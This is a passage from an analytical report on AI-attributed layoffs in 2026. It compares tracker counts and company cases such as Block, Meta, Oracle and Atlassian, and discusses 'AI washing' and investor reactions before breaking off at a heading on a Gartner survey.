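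A looser definition would not close the gap either. Even if every event outside Business Cycle counted as citing AI, the share would be only 16%. Another version of the tracker's page shows 9.9% of events as AI-Direct and 72.3% as Business Cycle, which would raise that share to 28%. It is unclear whether the difference comes from new events or from the language model relabelling old ones.

The comparison is fairer for technology companies alone. Tech Jack Solutions roughly splits their layoffs into 20% to 25% AI-Direct, 25% AI-Adjacent and 50% Business Cycle. The first two categories add up to 45% to 50%, which is close to SkillSyncer's 56%. The Tech Jack Solutions figures are round numbers without a published calculation, and the site does not specify whether they are shares of events or of people. Still, they suggest that AI's share of technology layoffs is roughly twice as high under a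 loose rule as under a strict one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the older and non-technology layoffs on the Tech Jack Solutions list.

### Shares of events and shares of people

Even with a fixed rule, there are two ways to calculate how much of a total companies blamed on AI. For SkillSyncer's late-June data they give:

share of events = events citing AI ÷ all events = 150 ÷ 267 = 56%

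share of people = people in events citing AI ÷ people in all events = 156,270 ÷ 185,894 = 84%

The results differ because the events citing AI were about four times as large, averaging 1,042 people against 253 for the rest.

The claim that most of the companies behind the 225,122 cuts pointed to AI is very close to a claim about the share of layoff events, because few companies had more than one event in SkillSyncer's spring data. The shorter claim that the 225,122 job cuts were "mostly blamed on AI" sounds like it is about the share of people laid off. Neither figure measures the share of jobs that AI eliminated.

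If SkillSyncer is the source of the September total, the claim is more likely to hold for the share of people than for the share of events. Rentier Digital's mid-July figure for events citing AI covers roughly 168,770 people, which is already 75% of 225,122. Unless SkillSyncer revised its earlier entries, the share of people would be at least that high even if no later layoff cited AI.

For "most" of the 519 layoff events to be attributed to AI, at least 260 would have to be. SkillSyncer had counted 164 by mid-July, so 96 of the 217 later events, or 44%, would have had to be attributed to AI. Between late June and mid-July, 14 of 35 new events were, or 40%. At that rate, the September share would have been 48%, just short of a majority.

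The share of laid-off people attributed to AI also depends heavily on how a tracker labels a few large companies. In SkillSyncer's June data, the events that did not cite AI covered 29,624 people. Oracle's entry alone was 30,254, so SkillSyncer must have labelled it as citing AI. Tech Jack Solutions labelled Oracle AI-Adjacent because, as of late April, the company had not confirmed that AI was the reason. Relabelling Oracle as not citing AI would cut SkillSyncer's AI share from 84% to 68% of people, but leave it at 56% of events.

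In other trackers' counts, a lower share of the people laid off lost their jobs in cuts attributed to AI. TradingPlatforms' August figures are 91,215 out of 163,427, or 56%. Tech Jack Solutions cites a first-quarter count by the news site Tom's Hardware, in which 47.9% of 78,557 technology layoffs were attributed to AI.

Layoffs labelled as due to AI can make up a smaller share of jobs cut than of layoff events. In CodeSunset's table for January and early February, eight of the 12 entries (67%) have an AI label. But those eight cover only 38,228 of the 77,528 jobs in the table (49%), because the entries without the label include large cuts at Citigroup and Amazon.

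### Amazon's cut of 16,000

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would cut 16,000 jobs, after cutting about 14,000 in October 2025. Trackers disagree about whether to label the January cuts as due to AI.

CodeSunset marks the Amazon layoff as not AI-attributed, noting that Amazon's stated aim was "reducing layers and bureaucracy", which does not mention AI. Duarte treats all 30,000 cuts as AI-related because Beth Galetti, a senior vice president at Amazon, had named advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. But the source Duarte links for this is a 2025 news story about the October round.

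The disagreement is about whether an explanation for one round of cuts also applies to the next. If the two rounds were parts of a single plan, Galetti's remark applies to both, and CodeSunset itself describes January's cuts as the second round. If January was a separate decision, Amazon's explanation at the time should count for more. CodeSunset's label seems better for the January cut alone, because it relies on what Amazon said about that cut. Duarte's label is easier to defend for the two rounds combined, but only under a rule that accepts AI as one reason among several.

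Challenger does not publish its label for each company, but it attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined, so it cannot have attributed all 16,000 Amazon job cuts to AI in those months. It more likely counted them as restructuring. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* lists 20,044 cuts in that category for January, which could include the whole Amazon layoff. Challenger may have labelled the October round differently. It attributed 37,319 cuts to AI in October and November 2025, which could include all 14,000 Amazon jobs cut in that round.

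It is unknown whether the 29,624 people in SkillSyncer's events that did not cite AI include the 16,000 whose jobs Amazon cut in January. Under Layoffs.fyi's rule, Amazon's cut would count as due to AI if a news report linked it to AI, whatever Amazon itself said.

In a short list, the label given to one large company can greatly change the share of jobs attributed to AI. If CodeSunset relabelled Amazon as AI-attributed, the share of jobs in its table with that label would rise from 49% to 70%, but the share of entries would rise only from 67% to 75%. Removing the doubtful AI label from UPS instead would lower the share of jobs to 11%. In SkillSyncer's much longer list, Amazon's label changes the share of people by about 9 percentage points and the share of events by less than half a point.

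### Challenger's AI count month by month

Challenger's series is the most useful for following AI attribution over time, because it goes back to 2023 and the firm publishes total cuts alongside it. Like the rest of Challenger's data, it covers every industry.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | about 4,700 | 48,307 | about 10% |
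| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | about 33,500 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | about 52,800 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The AI figures for March, April and May come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* and from CME Group. Those for July and August are in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) and *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the figures for October, November and the whole year. Subtracting the other months from the year's total leaves 3,961 for September. The total number of cuts for September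 comes from a Chinese news item, 每日经济新闻's *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026).

A few cells are estimates. January's AI figure is 7% of that month's cuts, and February's is the rest of the two-month total of 12,304. The overall totals for July and August come from subtracting the other months from the year's total and splitting the remainder to fit the percentages Challenger published.

AI was the leading reason every month from March through July. March, April and May accounted for 75,410 AI-attributed cuts, more than half of the year's total. April and May were also the two busiest months for technology layoffs in Challenger's count. AI-attributed cuts fell to 1,265 in October, then rose more than sixteenfold in November. A few large announcements cause swings like these, so one month's share is a poor guide to how common AI-related layoffs are becoming. Over the first 11 months, AI-attributed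 cuts were up 160% on the same period of 2025, while all announced cuts were down 41%.

Most of November's increase came from outside technology. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts were in other industries. Andy Challenger said insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

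One of those plans is probably Procter & Gamble's. Even if Challenger had attributed every technology and insurance cut in November to AI, another 8,332 AI cuts would have to be from other industries, and consumer products had by far the most cuts of any industry. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its supply workforce through automation. If Challenger attributed that plan to AI rather than to technological updates, a good part of November's AI count consists of factory and logistics jobs that the company may not eliminate until 2030.

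Challenger's series also shows that AI was the filed reason for at most 73% of technology cuts in the first half of the year. Challenger attributed 101,743 cuts to AI across all industries and counted 139,156 cuts in technology, so the share would reach 73% only if every AI-attributed cut had been at a technology company. The true share must be lower, because at least a few hundred of May's AI-attributed cuts were in other industries. SkillSyncer's share of people was 84% at about the same date. The two trackers cover different companies, but a lower share is to be expected from Challenger because it allows only one reason per cut.

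## The routes by which AI leads a company to cut jobs

AI can lead a company to cut jobs in at least five ways. Software has already taken over the work in only one of them. A single layoff can have several of these causes.

| Route | How AI leads to the cut | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Work already automated | AI does tasks that employees used to do, so the company needs fewer people | Records from before the layoff of AI doing those tasks, then steady output without rehiring, outsourcing or longer hours |
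| Expected automation | Managers cut staff now because they think AI will soon do the work | Plans in which the AI system arrives after the layoff |
| Paying for AI | The company cuts payroll to free up money for data centers, chips or AI services | Budgets that tie the savings to AI spending, and cuts in teams whose work AI does not do |
| Lost customers | Customers switch to AI products, so revenue falls | Cancellations by customers who moved to an AI product, and weaker revenue before the layoff |
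| Different skills | The company dismisses some people and hires others who can build, use or sell AI | Openings for the new skills at about the same time, and a headcount that recovers |

Most of this evidence is internal to the companies, but their memos, filings and earnings calls show which routes are plausible for some of the best-known layoffs of 2026.

### Block and work that AI already does

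Block announced on February 26 that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Jack Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team using the AI tools Block was building could do more and do it better. Block was doing well financially, with quarterly gross profit up 24% on the year before, and it raised its 2026 forecast the same day.

The main tool was goose, an AI agent (software that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions). Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, said in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) that employees had used goose for about 18 months and that engineers' productivity had risen 40% since September. She said a risk model that once took a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time.

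A 40% gain in productivity lets a company cut only 29% of its engineers without losing output, because it still needs 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, of them. Cutting 40% would take a gain of 67%, and staff outside engineering would need the same gain. The rest of Block's cut must have depended on future gains, on dropping some work, or on removing people it had not needed. Dorsey's letter supports the first explanation, because he wrote that the tools were improving faster every week. He also acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, but denied that this fully explained the cut.

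Dorsey's account of how he chose the number also suggests that it was a forecast. According to Fortune (2026), he and his colleagues asked how few people Block would need to keep its service running, satisfy regulators and meet its growth targets if they were building the company today with the latest AI. Their answer was an estimate for a redesigned company rather than a count of tasks that AI had already taken over.

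Ahuja answered people who blamed over-hiring by pointing to gross profit per employee. It rose from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of the increase in 2026 would come from the layoff itself, because Block's gross profit target of $12.2 billion is $1.22 million per employee with 10,000 employees and $2.03 million with 6,000. The earlier rise is better evidence for Ahuja's argument, but much of it probably came from lending. The division that includes Block's consumer loans supplied 68% of the growth in gross profit between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025.

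Block's results since the layoff have been good. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), which includes the first-quarter shareholder letter, reports that code changes per engineer in mid-April were over 2.5 times the January level. An internal tool, Builderbot, was making 15% of the changes, with a person needed only to approve the release. Incidents after a code change were over 70% less frequent in the first quarter than a year earlier, but almost two-thirds of that quarter came before the layoff. Dolphin Research's *Block (Trans)* (2026), a summary of the next earnings call, in August, reports that code changes per person were up 150% since the start of the year. That is also 2.5 times the starting level, so the increase seems to have leveled off after April. Gross profit was up 25%, and Block raised its forecast again.

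This is fairly strong evidence that Block can run its business with about 6,000 people. It is weaker evidence that AI replaced the other 4,000, because code changes measure activity and cover only engineering. Block did little early rehiring. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) found about four people who had returned by mid-March, including one who had been told the layoff was a clerical error. Block also expanded its field sales team, and Ahuja said the company had no hard cap on headcount. The August summary gives no new headcount, so the net change since February is unclear. Block is still the best-documented case of automation among these companies, and expected automation probably accounts for part of the cut.

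### Uber and work that AI may do later

On July 22 Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer-service team, which it calls community operations. The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) reported that this was the first time Uber had named AI as a reason for a layoff. A memo described the team as "too complex and siloed" to build AI on. According to CX Today, managers also warned that the most advanced AI could not scale on fragmented processes.

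If AI could not yet work well in the team, it had probably not taken over the jobs that Uber cut. The reported statements don't mention any AI system that was already handling customers' requests. Uber seems to have reorganized the team so that AI could do more of the work later. It also wanted more people working together in person, and it told the team's remote workers to move to a hub office. Anyone who resigned over the move would reduce headcount without appearing in a layoff count.

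People Matters noted that Uber did not disclose the size of the team, so the number of jobs is unknown. It is also hard to tell how much AI influenced the decision. Less than two months earlier, Uber had cut 23% of its human resources division, and an executive had described parts of the organization as "too complex and fragmented". IBTimes UK's *Uber Cut 23% of Its HR Staff* reported that Uber denied AI had played any part in that cut. The two memos described almost the same problem, but a tracker would label only the customer-service layoff as AI-related.

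In September Uber cut another 3,300 jobs across the company. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) reported that Uber did not cite AI, and that chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi wrote about removing layers and simplifying teams. He also said Uber would reinvest the savings in growth and innovation, according to *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This cut alone would reduce Uber's workforce from about 36,600 at the end of June to about 33,300.

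Uber was using a lot of AI by then, mostly in engineering. IBTimes UK reported that AI generated close to 70% of the company's committed code, and that AI agents wrote about 10% of live backend updates on their own. That 10% is not far below the 15% at Block, where Dorsey credited AI when he dismissed 40% of the staff. How much AI a company uses is evidently a poor guide to whether it cites AI as a reason for layoffs.

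To confirm that Uber's July cut was due to expected automation, an outsider would need to see AI handling a growing share of customer requests in the following months, without contractors taking over the rest. A drop in customer-service headcount would no longer be enough evidence, because the September layoff may have reduced it for other reasons.

### Meta, Oracle and the cost of data centers

Some companies cut payroll while increasing capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips). In the April memo on Meta's 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 closed roles, chief people officer Janelle Gale said the cuts were meant to improve efficiency and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). The quoted passage does not specify those investments, but Fortune (2026) took it as an allusion to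 AI, on which Meta was planning record spending.

Gale's explanation was about money, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors one about automation. He said one or two people were now building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Zuckerberg Just Told 8,000 Employees Their Layoffs Are a Line Item* (2026). In these statements, neither Gale nor Zuckerberg named an AI system or identified the jobs it had made unnecessary.

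Meta reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier. With no other hiring or departures, the layoffs would leave about 70,900, roughly 3,500 fewer than at the end of 2024.

Oracle's case is harder to classify. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report to regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), that adopting AI across its operations has reduced its workforce and may reduce it further. The statement is in a section on business risks, just after a list of other reasons for adjusting staff, including changes in management, products and strategy. It does not give a number of jobs or name an AI system. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that headcount fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 31. Severance and other exit costs rose to $1.84 billion, from $374 million the year before.

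The Next Web published two articles that interpret Oracle's job cuts differently. *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) treated the company's filing as an admission that AI was replacing jobs at scale. *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* described the cuts as a way to redirect cash into data centers. Both readings are plausible. Oracle named AI adoption as a cause, but it also spent $55.7 billion on data centers and had a free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of minus $23.7 billion. To close that gap through the fall in headcount alone, Oracle would have had to save about $1.1 million a year on each of the 21,000 positions.

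The filing also offers some support for the skills route. Oracle warns that AI tools may require new skills and that it may fail to retrain its employees. Its research and development spending rose from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion while its workforce shrank. That is consistent with a move toward more expensive specialists, though higher computing costs could also explain the increase.

SkillSyncer's disputed figure for Oracle would be about 18% of all the people in the job cuts it attributed to AI by mid-July. Public evidence cannot show how much of Oracle's cuts came from automation and how much from a need for cash.

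### Whether Meta's layoffs can pay for its data centers

Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion this year. Comparing that with the savings from 8,000 layoffs requires an assumption about what an employee costs per year.

In March, Meta was reportedly considering cutting 20% of its workforce, or about 15,800 people. Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein expected such a cut to save $5 billion to $8 billion in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $316,000 to $506,000 per person. Asianet Newsable reported a JPMorgan estimate of up to $6 billion a year for around 16,000 jobs, or up to $375,000 each. 24/7 Wall St. put the savings from replacing Meta's entire workforce at roughly $27 billion, an average of $342,000 per employee.

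With Bernstein's higher figure, which is the most favorable to the idea that layoffs can fund AI, the calculation is:

annual saving = 8,000 × $506,000 = $4.05 billion

share of capital spending = $4.05 billion ÷ $145 billion = 2.8%

| Source of the assumption | Yearly cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of $145 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, low | $316,000 | $2.53 billion | 1.7% |
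| 24/7 Wall St. | $342,000 | $2.74 billion | 1.9% |
| JPMorgan | $375,000 | $3.00 billion | 2.1% |
| Bernstein, high | $506,000 | $4.05 billion | 2.8% |

At $145 billion a year, Meta spends $4.05 billion in about ten days. Leaving the 6,000 open roles unfilled would save up to another $3 billion a year and bring the total savings to as much as 4.9% of the $145 billion. That $3 billion is planned spending, however, so saving it would not reduce Meta's existing payroll.

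The savings in 2026 are smaller still, because the layoffs took effect on May 20 and Meta has to pay severance. Shmulik expected the 20% cut to save $2 billion to $4 billion this year. A cut half that size would save $1 billion to $2 billion, or around 1% of capital spending. Layoffs cannot pay for the build-out, because even if Meta could operate without any employees, Bernstein's higher figure implies a saving of only about $40 billion a year, or 28% of the planned spending.

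The savings can still affect the figures investors watch. Meta's free cash flow was $43.59 billion in 2025, and Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026) gave a forecast of an 83% drop in 2026, which would leave about $7.4 billion. A full year's saving of $4.05 billion would equal 55% of that, and even the $1 billion to $2 billion likely this year would equal 14% to 27%. The effect on cash may be smaller, since technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares.

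The effect on profit margins is also larger than one would expect from the 2.8%. A company deducts most salaries from profit right away but spreads the cost of a data center over the years it expects to use it. Spreading $145 billion evenly over six years, an illustrative period, would cost Meta about $24 billion a year, and a saving of $4.05 billion would offset about a sixth of that. Shmulik thought a 20% cut would raise Meta's earnings per share by 3% to 5% in 2026, so the actual cut might add about half that.

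This makes Gale's word "offset" reasonable if she meant softening the effect on margins and cash flow. It does not mean Meta had to choose between the 8,000 employees and its data centers. It had $81.59 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, enough to cover the cost of those employees for 20 years at Bernstein's higher figure.

A software company that rents AI instead of building data centers could plausibly cover a large part of its AI bill with payroll savings. Euronext carried a report that Uber's employees used up the company's 2026 AI budget in four months, and Block's managers told investors in August that their AI budgets were rising, but the sizes of those budgets are unknown.

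### Monday.com and the fear of losing customers

AI products can also lead to job cuts at companies whose software they replace. Monday.com, which sells project-management tools, seems a likely example. In February, two CNBC reporters with no coding background used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a working tool for assigning and tracking tasks, according to UC Today's *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce*. If enough customers did the same and cancelled their subscriptions, Monday.com would have less revenue to pay its staff. Its shares had lost more than half their value in 2026 by the time it announced about 620 layoffs in July.

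The company's results before the layoff do not show customers leaving in large numbers. Lahiri (2026), in *Monday.com Slides To 52-Week Low After Cautious Outlook*, reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was up 25%, to $333.88 million. Net dollar retention was 110%, meaning that existing customers as a group were paying 10% more than a year earlier, even after cancellations. But the company's forecast for 2026 was weaker than investors had hoped, and these results came out five months before the layoff.

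The Next Web's *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce* reported that the company's filing described a leaner organization to support an AI-driven growth strategy. Monday.com said it wanted fewer layers of management and would put the resources into its people, product development and AI. That explanation is closer to the funding and skills routes. The company did not attribute the layoff to lost customers. It also denied that the layoff was a short-term way to cut costs or a result of AI-based efficiency, according to Globes' *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI*. The cut would leave about 2,480 people, based on an implied starting headcount of 3,100.

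None of these six companies is a confirmed case of AI causing layoffs by taking customers. A weaker version of this route is likely, though. If investors expect AI to take a company's customers, its share price can fall long before its revenue does, and managers may cut staff to show higher profits. Atlassian, which makes the project-management software Jira, was under similar pressure. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* reported that Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value between January and mid-March.

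### Atlassian and a different mix of skills

Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, announced on March 11 that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of its staff. Atlassian (2026) said it was cutting the jobs to "self-fund" more investment in AI and enterprise sales and to strengthen its finances. Cannon-Brookes acknowledged that AI changed the skills the company needed and the number of roles in some areas, but he rejected the idea that it was simply replacing people. Atlassian tried to keep people with the skills for an "AI-first" company, including strong performers and recent graduates.

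Unlike Meta, Atlassian is putting its payroll savings into enterprise sales and AI products. Much of that money will presumably pay other employees' salaries, so some of the jobs could return as different roles. The memo mentions that Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant for customers, had over 5 million monthly users, but it does not name any AI system that was doing the work of the people who left.

More than 900 of the eliminated roles were in software research and development, according to Enterprise DNA. Those cuts would fit either a plan to replace some programmers with AI specialists or a plan to have AI write more of the code. Atlassian's leadership had earlier predicted that the company would employ more engineers in five years, which could still happen if it hires others later.

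Changing the mix of skills this way is expensive. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* reported that Atlassian planned to finish most of the layoffs by June 30 and put the total cost at $225 million to $236 million. Cash severance makes up $169 million to $174 million of that, or about $107,000 per person, not including the cost of recruiting new staff.

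Atlassian's headcount over the next year or two would be a good test of these explanations. If it rises from about 14,400 back toward 16,000, with many of the new hires in AI and sales, the skills explanation would look right. If it stays near 14,400 while the business grows, automation or a permanent saving would be more likely.

### Which jobs might come back

The AI label doesn't distinguish between these routes, but they affect whether a company later rehires. If AI does a job well and costs less than an employee, the company has little reason to bring the job back unless the AI makes costly mistakes or becomes more expensive to run. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to take them over may have to rehire or use contractors if the technology arrives late.

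Jobs cut to raise cash are more likely to return, since the work may still need doing. Meta could rehire once its data centers bring in more money or its capital spending falls. It could also find that it manages well enough without those employees and never refill the jobs. If an AI product takes a company's customers, that company is unlikely to restore the jobs it cut, but the company that makes the product may hire.

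A company that replaces workers with people who have AI skills can end up with almost as many employees as before. Suppose one company automates 1,000 jobs, and a second dismisses 1,000 people but hires 900 others with AI skills. A tracker would record 2,000 layoffs attributed to AI, but employment would fall by 1,000 at the first company and by 100 at the second. The hiring would not help the second company's dismissed workers unless they could get one of the new jobs.

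Many announcements are too vague or too mixed to sort this way. The website builder Wix cut about 1,000 jobs, a fifth of its staff, and Ynet's *‘We had no choice’* reported that its chief executive blamed both AI and the strength of the Israeli shekel against the dollar. A stronger shekel makes Israeli salaries more expensive for a company that earns dollars, and that pressure could reverse while the effect of AI remained. The software company Elastic cut about 7% of its workforce. Its chief executive wrote in *CEO Ash Kulkarni's organizational announcement to Elastic employees* that advances in AI and automation were "reshaping how work gets done" and that the company had to operate with a leaner staff. He could mean that AI already does some of the work, that he expects it to, or that the company needs different skills.

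## Why companies may overstate or understate AI's part

AI washing means attributing a layoff to AI when other causes mattered more. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, quotes a February interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term. He said that he didn't know the exact percentage, but that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI was also displacing some jobs.

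Companies may blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons, which is called AI washing. Those who think it is common argue that investors react better to talk of AI than to an admission of weak sales or past mistakes, and that nobody outside the company can check the explanation. This is plausible, but the evidence is uneven, and by the summer of 2026 some companies had good reason to understate AI's part instead.

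Definitions of AI washing differ on whether the company has to be dishonest. Gartner, an advisory firm, calls it a "deceptive practice" in *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI*. The market research firm Forrester describes it as attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation, according to *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026). Forrester's wording could cover a chief executive who needs to save money and sincerely believes that AI will soon do the work, though Gartner's probably would not.

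### Other reasons to cut jobs

The most common rival explanation for technology layoffs is over-hiring during the pandemic. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told Rumage that many organizations "went overboard on hiring" and never had enough demand to justify it. He thinks AI now gives them a façade for letting those people go. Block's Jack Dorsey admitted to some over-hiring. But this explanation fits the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026, because companies have had years to correct the mistake. Meta's headcount grew 6% in 2025, so its 2026 layoffs are hard to describe as a late correction of hiring in 2021.

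The best evidence of financial pressure comes from company accounts. Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that Goldman Sachs analysts compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with others in the same industries. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs, and profits had grown more slowly. The analysts suggested that the real motive for the layoffs might be to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability.

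This comparison does not separate financial causes from AI. A company that borrows heavily to build data centers would also show fast growth in capital spending, debt and interest, and if it cut staff to help pay for the data centers, AI would be part of the cause. The comparison also does not show that higher interest rates were to blame, because interest costs rise when a company borrows more.

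The main evidence for weak demand is what employers told the public. In the first 11 months of 2025, they attributed 245,000 announced cuts to market and economic conditions and nearly 55,000 to AI, according to Challenger data in Fortune (2026). In the first half of 2026, they attributed more cuts to AI than to market and economic conditions. AI improved a lot between those periods and also became a more familiar explanation, so the reversal could reflect either change. The figures do show that many employers will blame the economy even when they could use AI as an excuse. However, weak demand is a poor explanation for the cuts at Block and Uber, which were both growing quickly.

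Companies may underreport tariffs as a cause of layoffs. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Rumage that a company blaming tariffs for layoffs risks an attack from the Trump administration. Companies avoid that risk in an anonymous survey. *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026*, a press release from the resume-building site Resume.org, describes a September 2025 poll of 1,000 US business leaders. In that poll, 39% named tariffs as a driver of layoffs, 55% named economic conditions and 35% named AI, according to HRTech Edge.

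Tariffs hurt companies that import goods and cannot raise prices enough to cover the cost. Federal Reserve governor Chris Waller said in October 2025 that companies were passing on roughly 40% of tariff increases to well-off shoppers, while poorer shoppers would "walk out the door", according to Fortune (2025). Tariffs could explain job cuts at a retailer or a device maker. Most software companies import very little, so tariffs probably account for few of their layoffs, except where their customers are cutting back.

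Companies may also be moving the work abroad. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian airline Qantas plans to cut 850 jobs and send some office work abroad, in an AI-driven restructuring with the consulting firm Accenture. The Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The telecommunications company Telstra cut roles in its own AI venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India.

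Both explanations could be true at Qantas, since a company can automate part of a job and send the rest to cheaper staff abroad. The union has an interest in the dispute, but outsiders can partly test its charge by looking for similar jobs opening in other countries. Duneja notes that several Australian businesses have shrunk at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, though those companies did not explicitly credit AI.

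### How investors respond

Cohan calls AI "the least bad reason" a company can give for layoffs, because blaming falling sales may lead investors to sell their shares, while citing AI makes the company look innovative. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies give this explanation because they think investors want to hear it.

If companies expect their share price to rise when they attribute job cuts to AI, they are usually wrong. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues did the largest study, analyzing hundreds of announcements by US public companies. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Goldman's analysts also looked at share prices, and CNBC made a smaller count, which Briefs and TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) both summarize.

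| Analysis | Layoffs covered | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | AI-related job cuts announced over the past five years | Close to zero on average; negative or close to zero in more than half of cases |
| Goldman Sachs | Recent layoffs in late 2025 that companies attributed to "benign" causes such as automation | Down 2% on average |
| CNBC | Layoffs at 23 S&P 500 companies that tied them to AI | 13 companies lower on May 15, 2026 than on the day of the announcement |

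CNBC's count is the weakest of these. It compares prices over periods of different lengths, during which many other things happened to the companies. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that at least 13 of the 23 fell. The 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, but that figure leaves out the other ten. If those had gained an average of 32.5%, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

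The results from Ma and Goldman are better evidence that investors do not generally reward layoffs attributed to AI, although Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception. However, Cohan claims that AI is a better explanation to give investors than the alternatives, and testing that would require comparing similar layoffs that companies explained differently. If admitting to weak sales would have lowered the share price by 5%, then citing AI and seeing no change is a good result for management. Goldman found that shares fell further when companies cited restructuring, which gives Cohan some support, but those companies may also have been in worse shape.

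Executives may also act on a mistaken belief about how investors react, because they are more likely to remember the jump in Block's shares than to know that the average reaction was close to zero.

### Who can check the explanation

Most of the records that would show whether AI replaced someone's work are private. Many announcements are even harder to check because they are worded as forecasts, which nobody can disprove at the time. Cappelli pointed out to Fortune that the headline may give AI as the reason, but the company itself often says that it expects AI to cover the work.

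Employees are in a better position than investors to judge a company's claims about AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) points out that they can compare what the company tells the public with their own daily work. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), also thinks that employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI. Some of what they know becomes public through Glassdoor reviews. An analysis that Axios describes found 4,278 reviews discussing AI at S&P 500 companies between January 2024 and June 2026. But reviewers choose to post, so they do not represent the whole workforce, and an unhappy review may show fear of AI rather than knowledge that the company's claims are false.

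Companies that lie also take a legal risk. Shargel warns of "serious repercussions" if financial regulators think a company has misled investors. That risk should discourage specific false claims, such as saying that AI handles 60% of customer requests when it handles 10%. But it gives companies just as much reason to be vague, for example by saying only that AI is changing how they work, which is true almost everywhere.

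### The survey in which 59% said they emphasize AI

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from another Resume.org survey, which polled 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. The company's press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reports that 59% emphasize AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs, because it "plays better with stakeholders than ...". HR Dive quotes a stronger version from the survey report, in which companies frame these decisions as AI-driven instead of giving "the real reason".

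The 59% combines two answers. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents said their company did exactly this, and 42% said it did so somewhat. The question covered hiring freezes as well as layoffs, so some of the 59% may never have blamed AI for a layoff. Many hiring managers have no part in writing layoff announcements. Resume.org sells to job seekers and benefits when a striking result gets press coverage, which is a reason for some caution about how it worded the question.

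Other answers in the survey show how little the 59% says about AI's real effect. Only 9% of respondents said AI had fully replaced certain roles at their company, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. The people of most interest are those who emphasize AI even though it has had little or no effect. If all 1,000 respondents answered both questions, the smallest possible size of that group is:

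59% + 45% − 100% = 4%

The survey shows that many companies slant their explanations, but the share that blame AI when it played almost no part could be anywhere from very small to 45%.

AI's share in the survey also depends on whether respondents can give several reasons for layoffs. When they could, 44% cited AI, 42% reorganization and 39% budget constraints. Only 17% chose AI as the primary reason, the same share as reorganization, while 15% chose budget constraints. These answers came from the same managers who said they emphasize AI, so even the 17% may be too high.

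### Gartner's survey of 350 executives

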